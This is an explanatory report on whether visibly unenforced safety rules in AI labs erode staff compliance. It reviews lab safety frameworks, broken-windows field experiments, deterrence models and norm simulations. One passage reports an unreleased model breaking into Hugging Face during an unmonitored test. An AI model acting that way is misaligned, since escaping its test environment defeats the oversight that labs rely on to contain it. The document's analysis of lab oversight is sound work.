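# How visibly unenforced safety rules erode compliance inside AI labs

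## What is a visibly unenforced safety rule in an AI lab?

A visibly unenforced safety rule is a written rule that people break in front of others who are bound by it, with no consequence those others can see. Whether such a rule makes people less likely to follow the other rules is an old question about workplaces. It now also arises in frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies wrote most of the safety rules their staff work under, and they usually also decide whether anyone has broken them.

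### The rules that bind lab staff

The central document is the frontier safety framework, a company's published policy on testing its most capable models for severe risks and on the safeguards that the results require. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe" harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and that September Anthropic adopted the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Twelve had done so by the time of METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, also counted at least twelve, more than double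 the number a year earlier. METR broke the policies down into nine elements:

| Element | What the company undertakes | Policies that have it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | To name the abilities at which a model would pose severe risk | 9 |
| Model weight security | To protect the trained model from theft | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | To limit misuse of a released model | 12 |
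| Conditions for halting deployment | To hold back a release while safeguards are not ready | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | To stop building the model while safeguards are not ready | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | To test in ways that do not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | To fix when tests take place | 9 |
| Accountability | To set up oversight of the policy | 12 |
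| Updating | To revise the policy over time | 12 |

All twelve companies had provisions for changing their policies, but only eight had a condition for halting development. Anthropic was counted among the eight because of a version of its RSP that it has since replaced. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next risk level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits it to delay in narrower circumstances, for example when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause.

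Employees encounter a framework as a set of narrower rules. Some require sign-off, a recorded approval from a named person or committee, before work may proceed. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, must approve each Risk Report, the company's periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose. Other rules require red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model behave dangerously to find faults before release. Anthropic has committed to continuing red-teaming and bug bounties for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons.

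Security rules control who and what can access a lab's systems. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, the controls on unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) include approval by more than one person. Models run in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments with outbound connections restricted by default. Monitoring rules are newer and require more computing. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) estimated that this takes roughly 20% extra computing, which gives a team short of computing time an obvious reason to want an exception.

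Stop rules require a lab to halt training, testing or release under a stated condition. The plainest is in OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which the company has been rewriting since August 2026. If a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, in biology and chemistry, or in AI self-improvement, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls fit for that level.

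Much of the other wording leaves room for judgement, which makes breaches hard to recognise. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends security levels for models with critical capabilities, but also lets Google go ahead if it "otherwise" assesses its security as adequate, for instance because it matches the security of comparable models. Anthropic describes the targets in its safety roadmap as public goals, "not hard commitments". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be mandatory before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but offers only initial guidelines while the company works on a framework to codify them. An engineer who continued a run without the documentation would have gone against OpenAI's stated view of good practice, but it is much less clear that she would have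 broken a rule.

### How a rule can lack force

A dormant rule is still official, but managers have left it unchecked or unenforced for so long that nobody knows whether they would enforce it. OpenAI, for example, promises to regularly review the controls on access to unreleased model parameters. If, hypothetically, those reviews lapsed for two years, an engineer with out-of-date access could not tell whether anyone would object to her using it.

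A company adopts a symbolic rule mainly to satisfy outsiders, with little intention or means of applying it. Intention is nearly impossible to observe, so a better test is whether anyone has the time, data and authority to enforce the rule. Symbolic rules often become dormant, but a sincere rule can too, once the people who wrote it have changed jobs.

A waiver is a decision to proceed even though a rule's condition for stopping has been met. Waivers are sometimes justified, and many safety systems allow them. Staff can probably see that the rule still matters when the lab records the exception in writing, with reasons, an expiry date and the name of the person responsible, but not when it simply goes ahead with a launch.

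Some safety rules go unenforced because nobody monitors compliance. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Monitoring was not running on the model, and the company had underestimated what it could do, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, as reported by Constantin. On that account, the failure was a gap in coverage rather than an employee's breach, since OpenAI made the monitoring mandatory afterwards. But it illustrates how breaches of unmonitored rules stay invisible, so colleagues learn little from them until an accident or audit reveals them, and then may learn a great deal at once.

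Selective enforcement means applying only some rules, or applying a rule only to some people, while similar breaches go unpunished. Suppose a lab dismissed a contractor for copying model weights without approval but overlooked the same act by a celebrated researcher. Staff would conclude that the rule depends on rank, rather than that nobody has to follow it, and that belief may do different damage. Anthropic touches on the problem in its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could automate AI research, it suggests controls that would stop employees from bypassing an internal usage policy, "up to and including the company's CEO".

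### Never triggered, or triggered and ignored

If a stop rule's condition has never arisen, nobody has had a chance to enforce the rule or ignore it. The lack of a stop therefore doesn't show whether the lab enforces the rule, though both critics and defenders of the labs can mistakenly treat it as evidence.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is a good example. The company assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower "High" level. An employee who watched its launches from April 2025 to the summer of 2026 therefore learned nothing about whether OpenAI would honour the stop rule for Critical cyber capabilities, though she may have learned a good deal about the rules for High models, which did apply. That changed on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capabilities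 in Astra, an upcoming model. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold.

In August OpenAI paused internal Astra activities that did not yet meet a set of stricter security controls, and it extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. Constantin reported that it also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning meant for deployment and put its largest frontier run on hold. Astra work that met the new controls could continue. Whether this satisfies a rule to halt further development depends on whether the new controls counted as the safeguards the rule requires. Senior staff could judge that, but an ordinary engineer who saw some Astra work continue could have thought either that OpenAI was following the rule or that it had waived it. The effects discussed below start from what such an engineer believes.

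Openly replacing a rule is different from ignoring it, because nobody who follows the new version is in breach. But the timing can make the change harder to interpret. OpenAI announced its rewrite in the same month that the Critical stop rule first came into play. It explained that a document dating mostly from December 2023 no longer fitted the systems it was building, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the Hugging Face incident and Astra as signs of growing risk. That explanation is reasonable, but a sceptical employee might still wait to see whether the new text is stricter than the old.

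### The company's promise and the employee's rule

A complaint that a lab "broke its safety rules" can refer to two different acts. The company may have broken a public promise, say by releasing a model without a test it had committed to run, or an employee may have broken an internal rule, say by switching off a monitor to finish a job on time.

A manager or a security team can discipline an engineer who breaks a rule, but when the leadership itself departs from the safety framework, enforcement has to come from the board, the public or the state. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so some broken promises have become legal questions. Outsiders can compare a company's publications with its promises, but they rarely learn which engineer ignored an access rule or what happened to them.

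A lab that publishes a safety report late may still have engineers who follow every security procedure, and the reverse is also possible. Any connection between the two kinds of breach depends on what employees infer. A broken public promise is an enforcement signal, an event from which staff can infer whether a rule will be applied, and the leaders who broke it are the people who would have to apply the internal rules. But it is a large step from seeing leaders break a public commitment to believing that nobody will mind a skipped access review, and the claim that employees take that step needs its own evidence.

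### The claim as a chain

Put as strongly as possible, the argument that visibly unenforced rules erode compliance runs like this:

1. Someone breaks a written safety rule, and colleagues see it.
2. The colleagues see no consequence.
3. They now think it less likely that anyone will enforce that rule.
4. They extend the doubt to other safety rules.
5. They follow the rules less.

Whether staff saw a breach, and whether they saw any consequences, has to be established for each company from its own documents, the testimony of current and former employees, and the record of dismissals and halted work. Some breaches would be widely visible. Anthropic promises to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and lightly redacted ones with all regular-clearance staff, and the reports must cover noteworthy departures from the safeguards it previously described. Consequences are harder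 to see. When an Anthropic employee reports possible noncompliance, the company promises to investigate, take proportionate corrective action and update the board every quarter. That commitment does not require the company to tell the rest of the staff the outcome, so a rule that it does enforce can look unenforced to them.

Private discipline affects how much an employee should infer from a breach that seems to go unpunished, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose she starts out 70% confident that her company is strict. A strict company punishes 80% of the breaches that colleagues notice, and a lax one punishes 10%. If all punishment is visible, seeing one breach pass without punishment should lower her confidence to about 34%. If she knows that half of all punishment happens in private, her confidence should fall only to about 60%. Research on deterrence and on how employees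 judge the chance of punishment bears on whether real people reason roughly like this.

The claim that noncompliance spreads from one rule to others is the step most open to doubt. Experiments can test it by showing people signs that somebody has broken one rule and counting how many then break a different one. The spread probably has limits, because a researcher who regards publication deadlines as flexible may still take the rules on model weights very seriously, however many reports are late.

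Doubt about whether a rule will be enforced doesn't necessarily change how people behave. Many people in AI labs follow safety rules because they think the rules are right, and seeing a breach might make them complain, resign or take more care. Studies of workplaces that tolerated violations or stopped inspecting provide evidence on whether such doubt changes behaviour. Investigators of industrial and space disasters can trace the whole sequence inside one organisation, but they start after the catastrophe and already know the outcome.

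Time pressure could also produce the same pattern without any learning. A lab rushing towards a release might waive a test in March, and its engineers might skip access reviews in April, because everyone was short of time. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing teams that are under equal pressure but differ in what they have seen happen to rule-breakers. No study found so far makes that comparison inside an AI lab, or otherwise measures how visible enforcement affects whether lab staff follow rules.

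## Does seeing one rule broken make people break others?

Seeing one rule broken can make people break others, but mostly when the rules are alike and the stakes are small, and the effect is probably weaker than the best-known experiments suggest. Those experiments took place in streets and car parks and measured petty offences such as littering.

### Why a breach might spread

Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, distinguished two kinds of norm. A descriptive norm is what most people in a place do, and an injunctive norm is what most people approve of. The two can conflict, as on a street where people disapprove of littering but do it anyway. People follow descriptive norms because the behaviour of others is usually a sensible guide. According to the theory, which norm people follow depends on which one has their attention.

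On this account, some visible breaches may do no harm. In a women's dormitory, Cialdini and colleagues left flyers in the mailboxes and varied the amount of litter on the floor. When the floor was clean, 10.7% of residents dropped the flyer, compared with 26.7% when it was heavily littered and only 3.6% when the sole litter was a conspicuous watermelon rind. A lone breach in an orderly place seems to draw attention to how well everyone else is behaving.

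Descriptive norms explain why people copy what they see, but not why litter would encourage theft. *The Spreading of Disorder* (Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg, 2008) proposes an explanation called goal-framing theory, which holds that people want to feel good now, to gain or protect resources, and to act appropriately. The wish to act appropriately is the weakest of these goals and depends most on outside support. Evidence that others have ignored a norm weakens that wish, so the other two goals take over and people become more willing to break any norm that is inconvenient. Keizer and colleagues call this the cross-norm inhibition effect.

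The theories also differ on reminders. Cialdini and colleagues expected that reminding people that others disapprove of littering would reduce it even in a filthy place. On the goal-framing account, a prohibition sign in such a place should backfire, because it makes people notice that others are ignoring it. Such a sign is about the closest thing in street research to a visibly unenforced rule.

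### The alley in Groningen

*The reversal effect of prohibition signs* (Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg, 2011) tested the idea in an alley in Groningen, the Netherlands, where shoppers park their bicycles. While the owners were away, the researchers attached a white flyer from a non-existent sportswear shop to each handlebar. Cyclists had to remove it to use the handlebar easily, and the alley had no bins. The researchers counted dropping the flyer or hanging it on someone else's bicycle as littering, and taking it away as following the anti-litter norm.

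The researchers left the alley clean, scattered cans, bags and wrappers in it, or sprayed graffiti on its walls. In some conditions they also put up a round red sign against litter or graffiti. They measured littering in every condition, so the graffiti conditions test whether seeing one norm broken weakens another.

| State of the alley | Sign on the wall | Cyclists | Kept to the anti-litter norm |
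|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 77 | 53% |
| Littered | None | 150 | 39% |
| Littered | Anti-litter | 150 | 30% |
| Clean | Anti-litter | 74 | 61% |
| Graffiti | None | 148 | 37% |
| Graffiti | Anti-graffiti | 150 | 28% |
| Clean | Anti-graffiti | 77 | 68% |

Without a sign, graffiti reduced compliance with the anti-litter norm about as much as litter did, as goal-framing theory predicts. More surprisingly, compliance was nine percentage points lower in a dirty alley with a sign than in one without.

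### A weak finding and a stronger one

The evidence that a sign makes things worse is weak. Keizer and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction, and got p-values of .045 for litter and .046 for graffiti. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect.) A two-tailed test, which also allows for the possibility that the sign helps, is fairer here because most people would expect a sign to help. It gives about .09 in both cases. An earlier study, Reiter and Samuel's *Littering as a Function of Prior Litter* (1980), randomly allocated signs and litter to six floors of a car park and found that signs reduced littering overall.

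The first attempts in Groningen, with about 75 cyclists in each condition, also failed to reach statistical significance. The one-tailed p-values for the sign's harmful effect were .092 for litter and .198 for graffiti. The researchers then roughly doubled the samples, and the larger groups seem to include the original cyclists. If a sign made no difference, testing at the 5% level and then testing again after doubling the sample would produce a false positive about 8% of the time.

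There is much stronger evidence that breaches matter where a sign is posted. With an anti-litter sign on the wall, compliance was 61% in the clean alley and 30% in the littered one. With an anti-graffiti sign, it was 68% when the walls were clean and 28% when they had graffiti. Both differences have p-values below .001 on either kind of test.

It is less certain that breaches matter more when there is a sign. Without a sign, compliance was 14 points lower in the littered alley than in the clean one, and with a sign it was 31 points lower. For graffiti, the gaps were 16 and 40 points. Keizer and colleagues pointed to the contrast but didn't test it directly. Their published percentages give a two-tailed p-value for it of about .08 for litter and .014 for graffiti, and these results aren't independent because both use the same 77 cyclists from the clean alley without a sign. Much of the wider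 gap comes from higher compliance in the clean alley, which accounts for 8 of the 17 extra points for litter and 15 of the 24 for graffiti. So the sign may have raised compliance in the clean alley rather than lowered it in the dirty one.

Another problem with all of these comparisons is that the researchers didn't randomly assign cyclists to conditions. They observed whoever came for a bicycle while each condition was running, and although they kept the time of day and the weather similar, the cyclists could still have differed between conditions. Such a difference could plausibly produce a gap of nine points, but much less plausibly one of forty.

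### Critics and replications

The alley experiment in *The Spreading of Disorder* has the same figures as two of the conditions above, so it is apparently not separate evidence. The other five experiments in that 2008 paper used different rules. When bicycles were locked to a fence despite a police notice forbidding it, 82% of passers-by went through a prohibited gap in the fence, compared with 27% when the bicycles were not locked to it. The sound of illegal fireworks raised littering from 52% to 80%. Passers-by stole an envelope with a visible €5 note 13% of the time from a clean mailbox, 27% when the mailbox had graffiti on it, and 25% when litter lay around it, although the test statistic for litter corresponds to a two-tailed p-value of about .06.

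The experiment with the rule most like a company's took place in a supermarket car park, where a sticker asked customers to return their trolleys and nobody punished those who didn't. The share of customers who littered rose from 30% to 58% when the researchers left four unreturned trolleys in the car park.

Wicherts and Bakker (2014) criticised this whole body of work in *Broken windows, mediocre methods, and substandard statistics*. They objected to confounding factors, repeated testing, the lack of scoring protocols and the failure to check whether two observers would score the same behaviour alike. That check matters because an observer who can see the graffiti also knows which result the theory predicts. They also cited a very similar study that didn't support the claim about signs. Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg replied in *Doing field studies* (2014). They accepted that field research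 gives up some randomisation and control in return for realism, and argued that the results should be judged together, across replications in different settings.

Those replications had mixed results. Keuschnigg and Wolbring (2015), in *Disorder, social capital, and norm violation*, repeated two of the experiments in Munich with two-sided tests. Littering at student dormitories rose from 35% to 54% when the bicycle park was dirty. Theft of a letter containing money rose from 13% to 20% when two wrecked bicycles stood next to the mailbox. But the effect on theft depended on the sum in the letter. Thefts of €5 rose from 10% to 21%, while thefts of €100 did not change. The €100 test had 90 people in each condition, so it could have missed a modest effect.

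Larger studies found weaker evidence that seeing one rule broken makes people break others. Volker's *Revisiting Broken Windows* (2017) replicated and extended the 2008 work and a later study by the same group. It ran 84 field experiments with 12,528 people in 33 neighbourhoods and found smaller effects than the originals. Lanfear's *Disorder in the Neighborhood* (2017) recorded 2,786 encounters with a lost letter in Seattle. It failed to replicate the increase in theft, though disorder did make people less likely to post the letter for its owner. O'Brien, Farrell and Welsh also found little support in systematic reviews for the wider "broken windows" theory that visible disorder leads to serious crime, as summarised in the Scholars Strategy Network's *How Broken Windows Do —and Do Not— Matter*.

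A cross-norm effect on minor offences therefore looks real but modest, and the effect on theft is doubtful. Neither result shows why breaches spread. Keuschnigg and Wolbring think people treat disorder as a sign that others rarely punish offenders, which would also explain why it spreads from one norm to another. Keizer and colleagues had rejected that explanation, arguing that the Groningen police tolerate littering anyway, so people can't learn much from graffiti about the risk of a fine. That is a good argument about the police, but cyclists in an alley with graffiti may still have expected less disapproval from other people.

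### How far a breach spreads

*Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers* (Goerg, Himmler and König, 2024) used random assignment to test what causes rule-breaking to spread and how far it spreads. In a Berlin laboratory, 278 people each saw how one earlier participant had reported the number on a die, knowing that higher reports earned more money. About half saw an honest report and the rest saw a lie. They then did their own task, in which they could earn more by breaking the rule.

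Among people who got the same dice task, 64% lied after an honest example and 84% after a dishonest one. Among those who had to say which side of a screen showed more dots, the rate of false answers rose from 52% to 72%. In a third group, who had to wait at red lights on a screen, violations rose only from 55% to 61%, which could easily be chance. A separate panel had rated the dots rule as more similar to the dice rule than the red-light rule was, so Goerg and colleagues concluded that breaches spread mainly to similar rules. But with fewer than 50 people in each group, the difference between the 20-point and 6-point effects could also be chance.

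Nobody in these tasks faced punishment, so beliefs about the risk of a penalty shouldn't have mattered. This is the best evidence that seeing a rule broken can make people less likely to follow it without changing how likely they think punishment is. It isn't conclusive, because some participants may have learned from the example that cheating was possible. Goerg and colleagues concede they can't fully exclude this.

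In a follow-up, people who saw one rule broken were more likely to break an unrelated one, apparently because they had first broken the original rule themselves. This time 95 people saw the honest or dishonest example and did the dice task themselves before they came to the red lights. Those who had seen a liar lied more often about the die and then crossed more red lights (79% against 61%). For another 67 people, the computer accepted only the correct number on the die, so they could not lie. Both groups then crossed 71% of the red lights, whichever example they had seen.

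Goerg and colleagues also hired 99 people to catalogue books for a university library and had about half of them first extract figures from texts about celebrities who had evaded tax or been accused of it. Of those 49 workers, 14 stole pens from the desk, compared with one of the other 50. Working with the texts hardly changed the number of books they catalogued. Survey respondents had judged theft to be more similar to tax evasion than slacking was, so this result also fits the idea that similarity matters, although only 15 workers stole pens.

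### From strangers in a street to colleagues in a firm

The street experiments lack most features of a workplace. Cyclists in the alley didn't know who had sprayed the walls, had no reason to expect to meet them, and could take a flyer home with almost no effort. Even the library workers were alone in a room for a single afternoon, reading about people they had never met. An engineer, by contrast, often knows which colleague skipped an access review, can ask why, and has a manager who could discipline them both. A good explanation might stop the breach from spreading, and a breach by someone senior might spread further than one by a stranger.

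Litter on the ground also shows both that somebody broke the rule and that nobody has done anything about it. None of the Groningen experiments described here varied punishment, so Keizer and colleagues went beyond their data when they ended their 2011 paper with the advice "do not place prohibition signs where the rules are not enforced". An experiment by Cialdini and colleagues in a hospital car park comes closer to separating the two. An assistant dropped a handbill in front of visitors, on a floor where the existing litter was either scattered or swept into piles. When the litter was scattered, 45% of the visitors then littered, compared with 18% when it was swept. The swept piles still showed that many people had broken the rule, but they also showed that somebody minded, which seems to have made a large difference.

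The street experiments shouldn't be used to estimate the size of the effect in AI labs, but its direction probably carries over for rules that staff regard as minor and similar. The Berlin results suggest that if a lab's leaders publish a safety report late, other documentation and disclosure rules are at more risk than the controls on model weights. The €100 result from Munich also suggests that high-stakes rules are at less risk. Both are inferences, and they depend on how employees group the rules. Staff who see all the rules as one safety policy may regard a late report and a skipped access review as the same kind of offence. A lab could find out how its staff group the rules by asking them to rate how similar the rules are, as Goerg and colleagues did with their panel.

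If people come to break unrelated rules by first copying the violation they saw, as the dice follow-up suggests, then a system that refuses access until a second person approves would help protect other rules as well as the access rule, because nobody could copy a colleague who had got round it. Fear of a reminder backfiring is a weak reason to stop reminding staff of a rule that some of them have broken, because the evidence for backfiring is a two-tailed p-value of .09 from a study in an alley where bicycles were parked.

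## How do employees judge which rules will be enforced?

Employees can't see what their managers intend, so they have to judge whether a rule will be enforced largely by what happened to the people they saw break it. In the Berlin experiments, people copied a breach even though nobody there faced punishment. In a lab, where a manager might punish an offender, each breach also gives colleagues evidence about how risky it would be to copy it.

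### When following a rule is worth it

In the model, an employee follows a rule when

p × S + M > C

Here p is the chance of punishment she expects if she breaks the rule, S is how much the punishment would hurt, M is how strongly she feels obliged to follow the rule, and C is what she gives up by following it. Most of this comes from deterrence theory. The economist Gary Becker proposed in 1968 that offenders weigh the risk and severity of punishment against the rewards of crime (recounted in Loughran, Brame and colleagues, 2015, *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents*). M accounts for people who would follow a rule even if nobody checked.

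Suppose an access review takes an engineer six hours, and she would give up twelve hours to avoid the punishment for skipping it and another two to avoid breaking a rule she thinks is right. She will do the review if she thinks the chance of punishment is above one in three.

### Learning from other people's breaches

The engineer doesn't know whether managers would enforce the rule. In this example, where all the numbers are invented, she starts out 80% confident that they would. She thinks a breach brings a visible consequence 60% of the time if managers enforce the rule and 5% of the time if they don't.

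Suppose an employee starts with odds of 4 to 1 that a rule is live (usually enforced) rather than dead (rarely enforced). By Bayes' rule, she should multiply those odds by the probability of each new observation if the rule is live, divided by its probability if the rule is dead. That ratio is 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42, for a breach that passes without consequence, and 0.60/0.05, or 12, for a visible punishment.

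| What she has seen | Belief that the rule is live | Chance of punishment she expects | Does the review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.80 | 49% | Yes |
| One breach without consequence | 0.63 | 40% | Yes |
| Two | 0.41 | 28% | No |
| Three | 0.23 | 18% | No |
| Three, then one visible punishment | 0.78 | 48% | Yes |

Two ignored breaches are enough to change her behaviour, and one punishment almost cancels out three ignored breaches. The recovery is this fast largely because she assumes that a company with a dead rule punishes only 5% of breaches, which makes punishment nearly conclusive evidence that the rule is live. If she assumed 30% instead, three ignored breaches would lower her belief that the rule is live to 0.43, and one punishment would then raise it only to 0.60.

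### Discipline that nobody sees

The table's figures apply only if she sees every punishment. If managers handle two-thirds of all discipline in private, three breaches that seem to go unpunished should lower her belief only to 0.68, and she should keep doing the reviews. If she wrongly assumes that she would see any punishment, her belief falls to 0.23 and she stops doing them.

Criminologists distinguish specific deterrence, the effect of punishment on the person punished, from general deterrence, its effect on others who learn of it. Private discipline can deter only the person punished, unless other staff know that it happens.

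### Certainty and severity

In the formula, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling its severity, but real people don't seem to behave that way. Cesare Beccaria argued more than 250 years ago that certain punishment deters better than cruel punishment. *Deterrence*, a review by the criminologist Nagin, finds that modern research mostly agrees. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer sentences for gun crimes had no apparent deterrent effect. In Florida, offending hardly fell when young people turned 18 and came under the harsher adult courts. Loughran and colleagues followed serious young offenders and found that longer stays in institutions didn't reduce reoffending either.

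Nagin refines Beccaria's principle, concluding that the chance of being caught is what deters people, partly because they can lose the respect of friends and family after an arrest, whatever the court decides. But being caught deters people only if it leads to something unpleasant. In one randomised trial, people who owed court fines were much more likely to pay when threatened with imminent jail, even a short stay.

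When a safety rule is visibly unenforced, colleagues know who broke it but see no consequence. Their disapproval could serve as one, but perhaps not for long. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* argues that people respond at first to signals that carry no penalty, then learn to ignore them. On this evidence, a lab that adds the threat of dismissal to a rule it never enforces will probably change little.

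Employees may be more likely to follow a rule that hasn't been enforced lately than one that managers openly ignore. Loughran and colleagues found that, for crimes committed for money, uncertainty about the risk of being caught strengthened deterrence among offenders who thought the risk was low. An engineer who doesn't know whether anyone still checks access logs may therefore be more careful than one who knows that nobody does.

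### From one rule to another

An ignored breach of one rule is also evidence about whether the same people will enforce other rules. Suppose the engineer sees three late safety reports pass without consequence, and her confidence that the reporting rule is enforced drops from 0.80 to 0.23. She started out equally confident about the access rule. If she is sure that the two rules are either both enforced or both unenforced, her confidence in the access rule also drops to 0.23. If she thinks they are unrelated, it stays at 0.80. If she considers these two possibilities equally likely, it falls to about 0.51.

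The best evidence on whether people generalise like this comes from research on crime. Anwar and Loughran (2011), in *Testing a Bayesian learning theory of deterrence among serious juvenile offenders*, found that an arrest for an aggressive crime raised offenders' perceived risk of arrest for money-making crimes too, though perhaps by slightly less. Beliefs about enforcement therefore seem to carry over, at least partly, from one kind of offence to another.

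The Berlin experiments suggested that breaches spread to rules that resemble the broken one. If employees are learning about enforcement, however, their doubts should spread to rules that depend on the same enforcer. If a security team polices access to model weights and the chief executive decides when to publish safety reports, late reports give employees little reason to doubt the access rules. They give employees much more reason to doubt any rule that the chief executive would have to back, even on an unrelated subject. An employee who believes that the security team would lose any argument with the chief executive has reason to doubt both the security team's rules and the chief executive's.

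### How a few defections become many

People differ in how many others must break a rule before they do. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, called this number a person's threshold and showed that small differences in thresholds can have large effects. He imagined 100 people in a square. One will riot even if nobody else does, one will join once a single person is rioting, one needs two others, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with a threshold of one had a threshold of two instead, only the first person would riot.

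In general, the share of people rioting at each step equals the share whose thresholds were met by the number rioting in the previous step. The process stops when the share rioting no longer changes from one step to the next. Granovetter also tried thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people rioted when the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was just below 12.2, and nearly everyone rioted when it was just above that.

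The access-review example produces thresholds of this kind. Suppose seven engineers start with the same beliefs and have the same amount of time at stake, but their felt obligation is worth zero, one, two, and so on up to six hours. The first skips the review. If nothing happens to him, the second stops complying, then the third, until only the engineer with the strongest sense of obligation still complies. If the second engineer's obligation were worth two hours rather than one, nobody would follow the first.

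A manager who visibly punished someone early on would probably break this chain. If managers still enforced the rule and all discipline were visible, the chance of six breaches in a row going unpunished would be about 0.4%. Large cascades should therefore be rare unless managers have stopped enforcing the rule or punish people privately.

Granovetter gives another reason why rule-breaking can lead to more rule-breaking. The chance that the police catch any one rioter falls as the crowd grows, so joining becomes safer. Something similar could happen in a lab where a small security team has to deal with dozens of offenders, or where managers can't risk disciplining half a team before a launch. In his model, friends also influence people more than strangers do, so a breach by a close teammate could influence an employee more than several breaches in another department.

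A team's behaviour is a poor guide to its members' attitudes. Granovetter imagined a city whose residents had evenly spread thresholds for joining a riot, a threshold being the number of others who must riot first. The city's full range of thresholds would lead everyone to riot, but about half of the crowds of 100 drawn at random from it produced no riot or just one rioter. Chance could likewise give two teams in the same lab very different records on access reviews.

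### Silly rules

If employees judge whether one rule will be enforced by looking at how others are, trivial rules could give them useful evidence at little risk. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule "silly" if following it brings nobody else a direct material benefit, however much it means to the people who follow it. For example, the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, mock a man for making his arrows too long and using brightly coloured feathers. The mockery shows everyone that the group still enforces its rules, even though the feathers hurt nobody.

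Their simulation put 100 agents in each group. Some were punishers, who always acted against a violation, and the others never did. In each round, agents met in pairs, one as the potential victim of a violation and the other as a bystander. An outsider obeyed the rule if the bystander was a punisher and broke it otherwise. Under an important rule, the victim gained one point if the outsider obeyed and lost one if he didn't. Under a silly rule, the victim's score didn't change, but the victim still learned whether the bystander was a punisher. Agents used Bayes' rule to estimate the share of punishers and could leave the group at any time. Punishers lost a small amount in every round for signaling their type. Apart from that loss, staying was worthwhile only if more than half the group were punishers.

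Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran this under three sets of conditions:

- **Good enforcement and confident members.** With 60% punishers and agents who were already fairly sure of that figure, silly rules only added costs. Groups with more of them shrank and collapsed more often as signalling became more expensive.
- **Good enforcement and unsure members.** The share of punishers was still 60%, but agents had little confidence in their estimates. When signalling was cheap and 90% of interactions involved silly rules, about 75% of groups survived, with an average of 50 members. Groups with few silly rules that survived lost most of their members first.
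- **Failed enforcement and unsure members.** With only 40% punishers, agents did better by leaving. Groups with many silly rules collapsed much faster, because their members found out sooner.

In the model, trivial rules therefore helped agents learn whether rules were enforced. If a lab's managers visibly enforce a small rule, such as one about labelling experiments, that could reassure staff after a troubling incident. If they visibly ignore it, staff could lose faith in the more important rules sooner. This is an inference from a model in which fellow members do the punishing, doubtful members leave, and agents never decide for themselves whether to break a rule.

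Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) found a different benefit in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. They used reinforcement learning to train populations of 12 agents, with eight at a time collecting berries in a simple two-dimensional world. Each berry earned four points, but one colour was poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, the berries it ate began to earn only one point each. The delay made it very hard for an agent to work out which berry had caused the drop.

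The agents could also zap each other, in which case the zapper lost 20 points and the target lost 35. In one condition, there were no taboos. In another, when an agent ate a poisonous berry, the others saw it change colour, and whoever zapped it gained 15 points overall instead of losing 20. In the last condition, this also happened when an agent ate a certain harmless berry.

The agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry only when it was taboo, and they learned faster when the harmless berry was taboo as well. Across 15 populations in each condition with a taboo, groups with the additional taboo earned more in the fourth, fifth and sixth of ten training stages, although only the fourth and fifth results remained significant after correction for testing all ten. Köster and colleagues attribute this to practice. Agents that punished violations of the harmless taboo got better at punishing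 in general, whereas each agent had to learn separately which berries to avoid. An earlier version of the work, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), found that the benefit tended to be larger when the poison was harder to identify, though not consistently.

The practice effect might apply to a new security team that learns to investigate small breaches before it faces a serious one. But the researchers supplied the taboos and guaranteed a reward for punishing offenders. Few employees who report a colleague can expect such a reward. The advantage was also temporary. Both simulations are theories about how groups sustain rules, not evidence about how current AI systems behave.

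### What the model leaves out

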